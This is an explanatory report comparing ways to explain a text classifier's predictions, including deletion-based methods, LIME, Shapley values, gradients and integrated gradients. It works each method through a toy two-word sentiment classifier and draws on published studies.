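# Explaining a text classifier's predictions: input words, decision triggers and training examples compared

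## What do the three questions ask about a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter has two labels, spam and not spam, while a language identifier has one for each language it covers. Most of the examples that follow use sentiment classification, which sorts reviews into positive and negative.

Developers can write the rules of such a program by hand, but the rules break easily because words interact. For example, "love" is good evidence of a positive review unless "don't" comes before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe supervised machine learning as the usual method. People collect texts and attach the correct label to each, then run a learning algorithm that fits a model to these pairs. A newer option is to ask a large language model for the label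 in plain words, though Jurafsky and Martin warn that such a model may be unable to explain its choice. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared prompted language models with fine-tuned encoders, smaller networks that learn first from general text and then from labelled examples. The encoders were at least as accurate on every benchmark and cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much to run. So purpose-built classifiers are still in everyday use, and people still need to know why a given text got its label.

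### From tokens to probabilities

In the simplest classifiers, you can see the reason for a prediction by reading the sum that produced it. Jurafsky and Martin work through a film review with a logistic regression model, which multiplies each feature of the text by a weight and adds up the results. The review contains three words from a list of positive words, each worth +2.5, and two from a list of negative words, each worth −5.0. These contribute +7.5 and −10. Four smaller features and a constant add about 3.3, for a total of 0.833, which a fixed formula converts into a 0.70 probability of "positive".

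Most current classifiers are neural networks, for which no such sum is available. *Neural Networks*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, describes a small neural classifier for sentiment. The classifier processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and stores an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. It then processes a text with tokens w₁ to wₙ in four steps.

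1. It averages the embeddings into one list of numbers, x = (e(w₁) + … + e(wₙ)) / n.
2. It computes a hidden layer, h = σ(Wx + b). W is a table of weights, b a list of constants, and σ a non-linear function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero.
3. It computes one score per label, z = Uh, with a second table of weights U.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. With two labels, a lead of about 2.2 in score gives a probability of 0.9.

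The non-linear function in the second step makes the network's predictions hard to explain. It lets the effect of "bad" depend on whether "not" is also in the text, so no single number in W or U is the weight of "bad". Without this function, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Larger models such as BERT, a widely used encoder, also recompute every token's embedding in each layer, using the tokens on both sides of it.

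The numbers in W, b and U are the network's parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that give a low loss, which is a measure of error. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a review is negative and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11; at a probability of 0.2, it is about 1.61. The training algorithm uses labelled examples to compute the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

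An algorithm called backpropagation finds these rates by working backwards from the loss with the chain rule of calculus. The textbook illustrates this with the function L = c(a + 2b) at a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2, where L is −10. One backward pass gives the rates −2 for a, −4 for b and 5 for c, so raising b by 0.01 lowers L by 0.04. The calculation is the same whether a, b and c are parameters or inputs. Durrett builds on this in *Interpretability*, a 2024 lecture, explaining that learning takes the derivative of the score with respect to the weights, while some explanations take it with respect to the features of the text.

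### Three things to vary

In *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models*, Wallace, Gardner and Singh (2020) sorted methods for explaining natural language processing (NLP) models by the question each method addresses. They presented this tutorial on 19 November 2020 at EMNLP, an NLP conference. They argued that neural models were accurate yet failed in counterintuitive ways, often because they relied on simple surface patterns to solve a task, and that developers had few ways to find out why. They hoped that explanations would expose such weaknesses, raise or lower users' trust as warranted, and help with hard-to-formalise qualities such as fairness.

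*Which parts of the input led to the prediction?* To answer this, an experimenter keeps the trained model fixed, deletes or swaps words in one text or shifts their embeddings by a tiny amount, and watches the output. This gives a score for each token and is called input attribution. Marasović lists seven other names in *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, including "saliency map" and "feature importance". Joachim Wagner points out in a January 2021 summary of the tutorial that a small change to the input usually leaves the label the same, so gradient methods track the loss, which changes even when the label doesn't.

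The tutorial put some methods under this heading that return an altered text instead of scores. In an example from *AllenNLP Interpret*, a software toolkit (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a review ends by recommending the film "to anyone", and the model labels it positive. Replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" changes the label to negative. The altered sentence is nonsense, but it shows something about how the model treats the word.

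*Which words reliably produce the prediction when they are present?* Methods that answer this question hold a word or phrase fixed and vary the text around it. They produce a rule or a phrase rather than a score for every token. Wallace and colleagues covered two such methods. An anchor is a small set of words in one input that keeps the prediction the same with high probability when the other words change. A universal trigger is a word or short phrase that pushes almost any input towards one label when added to it. Both are called "decision triggers" below. Wagner asks which triggers "always cause a particular prediction", but "always" is too strong because, by his own account, the search for an anchor stops once its precision passes a threshold, and a universal trigger "usually" works.

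*Which training examples caused the prediction?* Here the text stays fixed and the training set varies. Suppose a developer removes one labelled review and trains the model again. The parameters change slightly, and the probability for the text may change too. Training-data influence is the size of that change, and a method that measures it returns a ranked list of training examples. By the convention in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means that removing it should raise that confidence. Retraining once for every example takes far too long on a real training set, so practical methods estimate the change.

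Wagner puts "caused" in quotation marks, which seems right because a prediction depends on the whole training set. An influence score measures only how much one example affects the prediction.

Sun and colleagues divide the field more simply. They separate test-based methods, which identify the responsible parts of the input, from training-based methods, which identify the responsible training examples, and they add a hybrid category that traces important parts of the input back to training examples. This scheme reflects a real difference, since input attribution and decision triggers both take the parameters as given, while training-data influence concerns how training produced them. But it has no separate category for decision triggers, so it misses the distinction between a word's effect in one review and its effect in others. A high score for "bad" in one review doesn't show what "bad"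 would do in another, and a developer who wants to know how the classifier will behave on future reviews needs to know about the word's effect elsewhere at least as much as its score in that one review.

All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied to a model after it has been trained. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes post-hoc methods as generally model-agnostic, or not tied to one architecture. They differ from probing, which tests whether a network's internal vectors carry some property, such as a word's part of speech, and does not necessarily reveal why a particular text got its label. They also differ from explanations that a model writes itself, which are further output of the model and are not guaranteed to describe how the label arose.

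### How far an explanation reaches, and whether it is true

An explanation is local if it concerns one input and its variations, and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. *LIME*, the web page of a popular attribution tool, adds that a local explanation should reflect how the classifier behaves "around" the text in question. Some writers use "global" much more strictly; *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), for example, reserves it for cases where a person can understand "the whole logic of a model". A universal trigger gives far less understanding than that, but this report calls it global in a weaker sense because it involves a claim about nearly every input.

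Researchers disagree about which explanation methods are local and which are global. Wallace and colleagues listed anchors under "global decision rules". Wagner calls them local, because an anchor's rule covers only texts similar to the one it came from, and Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha (2022), in *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models*, also place them among the local methods. Wagner's reading is better, because a rule such as "if the text contains this word, the label is negative" looks like a general law, and a reader who takes it for one will expect it to hold for texts on which nobody has tested it. Training-data influence is also hard to classify. *SelfExplain* (2021) treats the retrieval of influential training examples as global interpretation, presumably because the search covers the whole training set, but the resulting list usually concerns one prediction on one text.

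Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Durrett contrasts it with plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. In his example, a model adds up fixed word scores of −1 for "the", −1 for "movie", +3 for "good" and 0 for "bad". It gives "the movie was good" a score of +1 and "the movie was bad" a score of −2, so it labels both correctly. Most people would accept an explanation of the second prediction that highlights "bad", but it would be false because "bad" contributes nothing to the score. The faithful explanation highlights "the" and "movie", which account for the whole −2. It looks absurd, but it would alert a developer that the model is broken.

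A faithful explanation would often uncover an artifact, a pattern linked to a label in the training data but not in the task itself. Choudhary and colleagues mention the example of snow for an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. A classifier that relies on an artifact can score well on test data from the same source, because the pattern is there too, and then fail on texts from elsewhere. This is a major reason for wanting faithful explanations.

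It is difficult to check whether an explanation of a real network is faithful. Wallace and colleagues wrote that there is "fundamentally no ground-truth" to evaluate an interpretation against. They described gradient-based methods as largely faithful and listed faithfulness among the open problems in the same outline. Durrett could call one explanation false only because he had written down the model's word scores himself.

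### A classifier with two words in it

The same trick gives a test case for all three kinds of explanation. The text is a review that Wagner uses in his summary: "The movie was mediocre, maybe even bad." The classifier is an invention with two labels and a single rule:

- if the text contains "mediocre" or "bad" or both, the probability of "negative" is 0.9;
- if it contains neither, the probability of "negative" is 0.2.

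"Positive" gets the remaining probability, which is 0.1 when "negative" gets 0.9 and 0.8 when "negative" gets 0.2. The classifier therefore labels Wagner's review "negative" with a probability of 0.9. The rule fully determines the output, so anyone can work out the output for any other text by hand and compare an explanation with what the classifier does.

Input attribution assigns a score to each of the seven words in the review. How much of the 0.9 is due to "mediocre", and how much to "bad"? Should "maybe" get a nonzero score, given that a human reader would take it as softening the verdict?

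Finding decision triggers means considering other texts besides this one. Which words of the review would keep the prediction "negative" if everything else in the sentence changed? Is there a word that would produce the same label when added to any review, even a glowing one?

Training-data influence needs an extra assumption, because a learning algorithm could arrive at the same 0.9 and 0.2 from two quite different collections of labelled reviews. Suppose the classifier learned its rule from one particular collection, in which some reviews contain "mediocre", some contain "bad", some contain both and many contain neither. The question is then which of those reviews would change the 0.9 if a developer removed it and trained the classifier again, and in which direction.

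## Which words led to this prediction, judged by removing words?

The most direct form of input attribution is to delete a word and run the classifier again. If the probability of the predicted label falls, the word supported that label. Four well-known methods build on this idea, but differ in which words they delete together and how they turn the resulting probabilities into an explanation. All four are model-agnostic because they need only the classifier's output. The computation they require can be measured in model calls, one for each text the classifier processes.

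### Deleting one word at a time

Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn and puts it back before deleting the next. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the score of word xᵢ in a text x as

score(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

where y is the label that the classifier gives the full text and f is the probability of that label. A positive score means that the deletion made the classifier less sure. *Jevidence* (2026), which applies the method to units of a document, counts one call for each deletion and one for the original, so a text of n words takes n + 1 calls.

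Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, had earlier scored words on a different scale, the relative change in cross-entropy loss, (S′ − S)/S, where S and S′ are the losses before and after deleting the word. (The printed formula reverses the subtraction, but that would limit scores to at most 1, and their tables contain scores as high as 104.) A word's score is the average change over all the test sentences that contain it. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in their most accurate sentiment network and 3.3 in their simplest one, and they concluded that the better network was more sensitive to sentiment words.

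Some of that gap may come from the scale. Suppose deleting a word leaves two classifiers at a probability of 0.5. The score is about 68 for the one that started at 0.99 and about 2 for the one that started at 0.8, so a confident classifier gets high scores partly because it is confident. The plain difference in probability doesn't have this problem.

Scores can also be negative, which is useful for finding mistakes. In the sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83, meaning that deleting it cut the loss by 83%. The network had presumably treated "skip" as advice to avoid the film.

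Leave-one-out has a more serious weakness when either of two words is enough to produce the prediction. The two-word classifier gives "The movie was mediocre, maybe even bad" a 0.9 probability of "negative". Deleting either "mediocre" or "bad" leaves the other in place, so the probability stays at 0.9. Leave-one-out therefore gives all seven words a score of 0, including the only two that the classifier uses. Each score correctly describes the effect of deleting one word, but a developer who read the scores as shares of credit would conclude that no word mattered.

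Removing one word at a time can easily miss words that a real classifier relies on. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested this method on classifiers whose important words they knew. It did badly on decision trees because, they explained, changing a single feature often has no effect on a tree's prediction.

One remedy is to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second program to search for such sets. For the toy review, the smallest set is "mediocre" and "bad", which is right, but a set doesn't show how much each word contributed.

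Leave-one-out is still in use. *Jevidence* trains a faster attribution method to reproduce leave-one-out scores, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) proves that an algorithm can estimate all the scores together. Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm's complexity grows with the size of the model's computation divided by a tolerance ε, and isn't also multiplied by the number of tokens. The algorithm needs access to the inside of the model because it has to fade tokens out gradually instead of deleting them.

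### Deleting until the label is about to change

Input reduction keeps deleting. At each step it scores the remaining words and removes the one with the lowest score:

x ← x without xⱼ, where j = argminᵢ score(xᵢ)

Input reduction stops when the next deletion would change the label, and returns the remaining words. With exact leave-one-out scores, a review of n words takes up to n(n + 1)/2 model calls after the first, which is 28 for the toy review and 45,150 for a 300-word review. Feng and colleagues instead used a gradient approximation that scores all the words in one forward and one backward pass. They report that it chose the same words for removal as the exact search.

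Feng and colleagues removed unimportant words step by step in three tasks: answering a question about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering a question about an image (VQA), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. To make the remaining text as short as possible, they let the search consider the five least important words at each step instead of only the least important one.

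The networks kept their answers when, on average, only 2.27 words were left on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the network's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing", and confidence in "contradiction" fell from 0.977 to 0.706. Across all examples, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

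Unlike the models, people did much worse on the reduced texts. Feng and colleagues took 200 correctly classified examples per task and showed the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. Scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD, from 76.1 to 40.6 on VQA, and from 76.4 to 27.7 on the SNLI pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. When workers had to choose between a reduced text and one that had lost the same number of words at random, they picked the reduced text between 42% and 62% of the time.

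Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training doesn't train a network to give fragments low confidence, so its confidence stays high when words that a person needs are removed. In one example, the question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named a different place for each team. The first word removed was "Broncos". No person could then answer, but the network's confidence stayed at about 0.9, even after the question was reduced to "Where did practice Super?"

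They then trained the networks further to make uncertain predictions on reduced texts, which left accuracy on normal texts almost unchanged. The average remainder grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD but only from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI, so overconfidence may not fully explain the short remainders on SNLI. When they gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a network with a different architecture, it produced the same label 81.3% of the time. If two networks give the same label to "dancing", both have probably learned an artifact, meaning an association from the training data.

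The surviving words are therefore a poor explanation of the original prediction. They are enough to produce the label on their own, but the classifier may have relied on other words when those were present. In the toy review, all seven words start with a score of 0, so a tie-break decides which one the program deletes first. If it deletes the leftmost of the tied words, it removes "The", "movie", "was" and "mediocre", after which the score of "bad" rises to 0.7 and "bad" survives alone. If it deletes the rightmost, it deletes "bad" first and "mediocre" survives.

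The problem is worse when the label is the classifier's default. The toy classifier gives "A warm and funny film" a 0.8 probability of "positive" because the text contains neither of its two words. The confidence stays at 0.8 whichever words are deleted, so input reduction ends with one arbitrary word that played no part in the prediction.

These experiments used networks from 2018, but the underlying redundancy remains. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) observes that many different prompts lead a large language model to the same or nearly the same output, and looks for the shortest one that does. That is sensible for saving computation. For explaining a prediction, varying the rest of the text, as anchors do, is a better test of whether some words are sufficient than removing it.

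### Deleting at random and fitting a line

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes several words at once and repeats this thousands of times. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the procedure for one text x.

1. Treat the text as a row of switches z, with zᵢ = 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Draw N random settings of the switches, delete the words that are off, and record the classifier's probability f(z) for each shortened text.
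3. Give each sample a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the sample and the full text and σ, the kernel width, controls how fast the weight falls.
4. Find the constant b and word scores w that minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − b − w·z)², with at most K scores different from zero.

The limit K keeps the explanation short. The program chooses the K words with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then computes their scores by least squares. It calls the model N times, once for each sample. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining a text classifier's prediction with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, and they used 15,000 samples in their simulated experiments.

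"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanations highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labelled atheism. The held-out posts had the same pattern.

For the toy review, suppose that each deleted word multiplies a sample's weight by a number k, and that there are enough samples to cover all the combinations of deletions. This is simpler than LIME's own formula, but when k is below 1 it also gives less weight to texts with more deletions. The five irrelevant words drop out of the calculation, so the score of "mediocre" is the average probability in samples that contain it minus the average in samples that don't.

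With "mediocre" present, the probability is 0.9. Without it, the probability is 0.9 if "bad" is still there and 0.2 if "bad" is also removed. At k = 1, the two cases without "mediocre" have equal weight, so their average is 0.55 and the score is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35. At k = 0.25, the case with "bad" still present has four times the weight of the other, so the average rises to 0.76 and the score falls to 0.14. In general, the score is 0.7k/(1 + k), and "bad" gets the same score by symmetry.

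Both calculations use the same classifier and review, and only the weighting differs. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) studied the weighting that LIME used by default. LIME first picks at random how many distinct words to delete, then which ones, and deletes every occurrence of each. A sample's weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. In a seven-word review, a sample missing one word has a weight of 0.96, and a sample missing six has a weight of 0.05. With these settings and no limit K, the calculation gives "mediocre" and "bad" about 0.24 each. The other five words, including "maybe", get about 0.01 each even though the classifier ignores them, because LIME fits a linear model to a rule that isn't linear.

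Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that, with enough samples, LIME gives large scores to the words that matter in simple decision trees and small scores to the rest. But they know of no principled way to choose the kernel width, and the choice can greatly affect the scores. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the label (a negative score) at a width of about 0.1 and supported it (a positive score) above 0.2. The default is 0.25. Researchers have since proposed many modified versions of LIME. A 2025 survey, *Which LIME should I trust?*, sorts them by the problems they address, prominently stability and robustness.

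### Averaging over every order

Shapley values remove the need to choose a kernel width. They come from cooperative game theory, which uses them to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are words. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives the definition in terms of orderings: add the words one at a time in some order, note how much the output changes when word i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. Grouping the orders by the set S of words that came before word i gives the more common formula

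φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over all the sets S that leave out word i.

In the toy review, adding "mediocre" raises the probability of "negative" from 0.2 to 0.9 if "bad" has not been added yet, and changes nothing if it has. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so "mediocre" gets half of 0.7, or 0.35. "Bad" also gets 0.35, and the other words get 0. The scores add up to 0.7, the difference in the probability of "negative" between the full review and an empty one.

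*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls this property local accuracy. It proves that among explanations made up of a constant plus one score per word, only Shapley values have local accuracy and two other properties. The first is that absent words get no credit. The second is that a word's score never falls when the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. LIME lacks local accuracy. For example, at k = 1 its fitted line gives the full toy review a "probability" of 1.075.

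The proof is a good argument for Shapley values if a developer wants to divide the whole output among the words, but it doesn't show that developers should want this. It also doesn't settle how to define the output when some words are missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average over the values that the missing inputs might have taken. With text, people usually delete the words or replace them with a placeholder. Either can produce sentences that nobody would write, which complicates any test of faithfulness.

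An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words, or 2ⁿ calls. That is 128 for the toy review and over a million for a text of 20 words. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, samples subsets and fits a line as LIME does. *Which Explanation Should I Choose? (2022)* treats it as one case of a general recipe in which someone picks a simple model, a way of perturbing the input and a loss. KernelSHAP gives a sample with m of the n words present the weight

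π(m) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, m) · m · (n − m) ]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m words from n. Lundberg and Lee proved that with this weighting the least-squares scores are the Shapley values. For seven words the weight is 0.143 when one or six words are present and 0.014 when three or four are. Nearly empty texts therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives them almost no weight. The full and the empty text have infinite weight, so the line must pass through both.

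The user decides how many subsets to sample, and long texts need many. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compared KernelSHAP at 1,000 samples per text with a near-exact calculation on four text collections. For each text, it measured KernelSHAP's largest error as a share of the largest word score. The median ranged from 10% to 43% across the collections, and errors of that size can easily change how the words rank. The paper left out IMDb film reviews because texts that long would have needed far more than 1,000 samples for a reliable estimate.

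### Why the scores disagree

| Method | Deletions considered | Score of "mediocre" and of "bad" | Model calls for n words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One word at a time | 0 | n + 1 |
| Input reduction | One after another, until the label would change | No score; one of the two survives | Up to n(n + 1)/2, plus 1 |
| LIME, k = 0.25 | Random sets, with small ones favoured | 0.14 | One per sample, often 5,000 |
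| LIME, k = 1 | Random sets, all weighted equally | 0.35 | One per sample, often 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | Every set | 0.35 | 2ⁿ |
| KernelSHAP | A sample of sets, with very small and very large ones favoured | About 0.35 | One per sample; the user sets the number |

Every score in the table follows from the rule that "mediocre" scores 0.7 times the share of cases in which "bad" is missing. Leave-one-out never deletes both words, so the share and the score are both 0. The share is one fifth for LIME at k = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.14, and half for LIME at k = 1 and for Shapley values, which gives 0.35. A method that started from an empty text and added one word would have a share of 1 and a score of 0.7. All four scores accurately describe the same classifier on the same review, so a word score means little unless you know which deletions produced it.

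LIME at k = 1 and Shapley values agree here only because exactly two words share the credit. If the review also contained "dull" and any of the three words were enough for 0.9, Shapley values would give each word a third of 0.7, or 0.23. LIME at k = 1 would give each word 0.175, because the other two are both missing in only a quarter of the cases.

The same dependence appears in real networks. Feng and colleagues tracked leave-one-out scores as they shortened a question about which company had won a free advertisement. "Advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed a single word that had seemed unimportant.

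### Scoring groups of words in long texts

One number per word can't express "either of these is enough". It also fails on phrases such as "never fails to impress", where "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give scores to groups as well. Their method writes the output after deleting a set of words D as a sum over groups T:

f(D) = Σ_T (−1)^|D ∩ T| · F(T)

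Each term changes sign once for every word in its group that is removed. The toy review needs only four terms: 0.725 for the empty group, 0.175 for "mediocre", 0.175 for "bad" and −0.175 for the pair. The pair's term is negative because the two words' effects overlap. Together, the four terms reproduce the classifier's output for all 128 ways of deleting words from the review, which none of the single-word explanations can do.

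A text of 1,000 words has too many groups of words to check one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter, and uses an error-correcting code from telecommunications to choose which words to hide in each call to the classifier, so that it can work out those groups' effects from the results. Kang and colleagues tested it on 160 film reviews with a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, replacing hidden words with a placeholder. They scored each explanation on how well it predicted the classifier's output for 10,000 random maskings of the review, with 1 meaning a perfect fit and 0 meaning no better than always guessing the average.

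| Length of review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

SHAP's scores are very low, partly because the test is somewhat unfair to it. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the output when a random set of words is removed. The comparison with LIME is more informative. Group scores improve the fit over LIME's by 0.12 to 0.17, but on long reviews even SPEX leaves over a quarter of the variation unexplained.

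SPEX also needed many calls in these tests, 16,128 for texts of 8 to 11 words and 43,008 for the longest. An 11-word text has only 2,048 possible deletions, so trying them all would take fewer calls for short reviews.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of calls to the classifier by a factor of about ten for an equally good fit. They noticed that when a group of words matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains a large set of small trees to imitate the classifier on randomly masked texts, then computes the group scores from the trees. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, total running time fell by a factor of about three. The method does less well when large groups matter but their parts don't.

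Scoring larger pieces of a long text takes less computation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to whole sentences, which leaves about 15 to 24 pieces to remove or keep per prompt, but doesn't show which word in a sentence mattered. ProxySPEX keeps the individual words, but it needs about 200 group scores to describe one film review well. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are harder to read than a list of words, and few people would read all 200.

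## Which words led to this prediction, judged by gradients?

Deletion methods run the classifier many times because each run tests only one altered text. Gradient methods measure how the output would change if a token changed by a tiny amount, and backpropagation computes this for all the tokens at once. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers (the family of networks that includes BERT), treats the two approaches as closely related, since a gradient is what a perturbation method measures as the perturbation shrinks towards zero.

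### Turning a gradient into a score

An embedding in the standard BERT model has 768 numbers, so the gradient for one token also has 768 numbers. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, list the usual ways of reducing them to one score. The plain gradient method takes the gradient's length:

score(xᵢ) = ‖∇ᵢ f(x)‖

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, f is the output to be explained and ∇ᵢ f is its gradient with respect to xᵢ. The score is a length, which can't be negative, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token supports the label. Some researchers average the gradient's 768 numbers instead. The average can be negative, but its sign only shows whether the output would rise or fall if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to any edit of the text.

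Gradient times input gives a more useful sign:

score(xᵢ) = ∇ᵢ f(x) · xᵢ

The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The score estimates how much f would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, so a positive score means the token supports the label and a negative score means it counts against the label. The estimate is exact for a weighted sum, such as Jurafsky and Martin's film-review model, because the gradient is a feature's weight and the input is its value.

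If f is the loss, the signs flip, because a supporting word lowers the loss. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) therefore negate the scores. They also compute the loss for the predicted label rather than the correct one, so that the scores explain the prediction even when it is wrong.

These choices can change an explanation completely. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, the gradient's length ranks "eastwood" as the most important token for a BERT sentiment classifier, while gradient times input and LIME both give it the lowest score in the sentence. Part of the disagreement may be only about sign, since a word that counts strongly against the label can have a long gradient and a very negative gradient-times-input score. A developer would still not know from these scores whether the classifier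 associates actors' names with a label.

### Where the gradient is zero

The toy classifier needs a continuous form before it can have gradients. Let a and b mark the presence of "mediocre" and "bad", with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

f(a, b) = 0.2 + 0.7 · (1 − (1 − a)(1 − b))

When a and b are 0 or 1, this matches the original rule. The gradient is 0.7(1 − b) for "mediocre" and 0.7(1 − a) for "bad". In the review, a = b = 1, so both gradients are 0, and multiplying them by the input leaves them at 0. Leave-one-out gave zeros here for the same reason.

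Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard it as a basic defect that the gradient can be zero for a feature that affects the output. They argue that if an input and a reference input differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must receive some credit. Their counterexample is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is responsible for the whole output. This problem, called saturation, matters in practice because a confident classifier's probability is nearly flat close to 1.

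SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + noise)

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) designed SmoothGrad for image classifiers, whose gradients can fluctuate sharply between two pictures that look identical. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They judged the results by eye because they had no ground truth. For text, Wallace and colleagues add the noise to every token's embedding.

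Smoothing removes jitter but doesn't fix saturation. In the toy review, noise moves b to 1 + ε, where ε is as often positive as negative. The gradient for "mediocre" becomes −0.7ε, which averages to 0.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

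score(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ f(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The baseline for the toy review is a = b = 0. At a fraction t of the way along the path, a and b both equal t, and each word's gradient is 0.7(1 − t). The gradient falls steadily from 0.7 to 0, so each word's score is the average, 0.35. A positive score means moving the word from its baseline to its real value raised the output on balance.

The two scores add up to 0.7, the change from 0.2 to 0.9. Exact scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps, and developers can use completeness to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the right value. With 20 steps, each word in the toy example gets 0.3325 and the total is 5% too low.

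Shapley values also gave each word 0.35. The two methods must agree here because the toy formula changes at a constant rate when only one of a and b varies, but they can differ for other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, which is the smaller one along the entire path, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

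A more serious problem for text is that the path runs through points that are not texts. Suppose a second classifier has (1 − b)² in place of (1 − b) in the toy formula. It gives the same probability as the first for every possible review, since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. But integrated gradients now give "mediocre" 0.23 and "bad" 0.47. These scores differ from the first classifier's only because of values of b between 0 and 1, where the word is neither present nor absent. Methods that delete whole words would give the two classifiers identical explanations.

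Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from a list of desirable properties and argued that it was the only method of its kind to satisfy them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four revised sets of conditions. These proofs strengthen the mathematical justification for the method, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

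### The search for a neutral word

Because of completeness, the scores explain the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline, so the explanation depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero. A sentiment classifier's baseline can't meet this condition for both labels, since a probability near 0 for "negative" means one near 1 for "positive". The toy baseline gives "positive" a probability of 0.8. "A warm and funny film" contains neither of the toy classifier's words, so it matches the baseline. Every word in it correctly scores 0, but these scores don't explain why the review is positive.

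For images, a black picture is a natural baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings, while acknowledging that this "does not correspond to a valid input". They argued in its defense that unimportant words tend to end up with small embeddings. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects that an all-zero embedding could happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning, and recommends the mask token instead, which models like BERT learn to treat as a stand-in for a hidden word.

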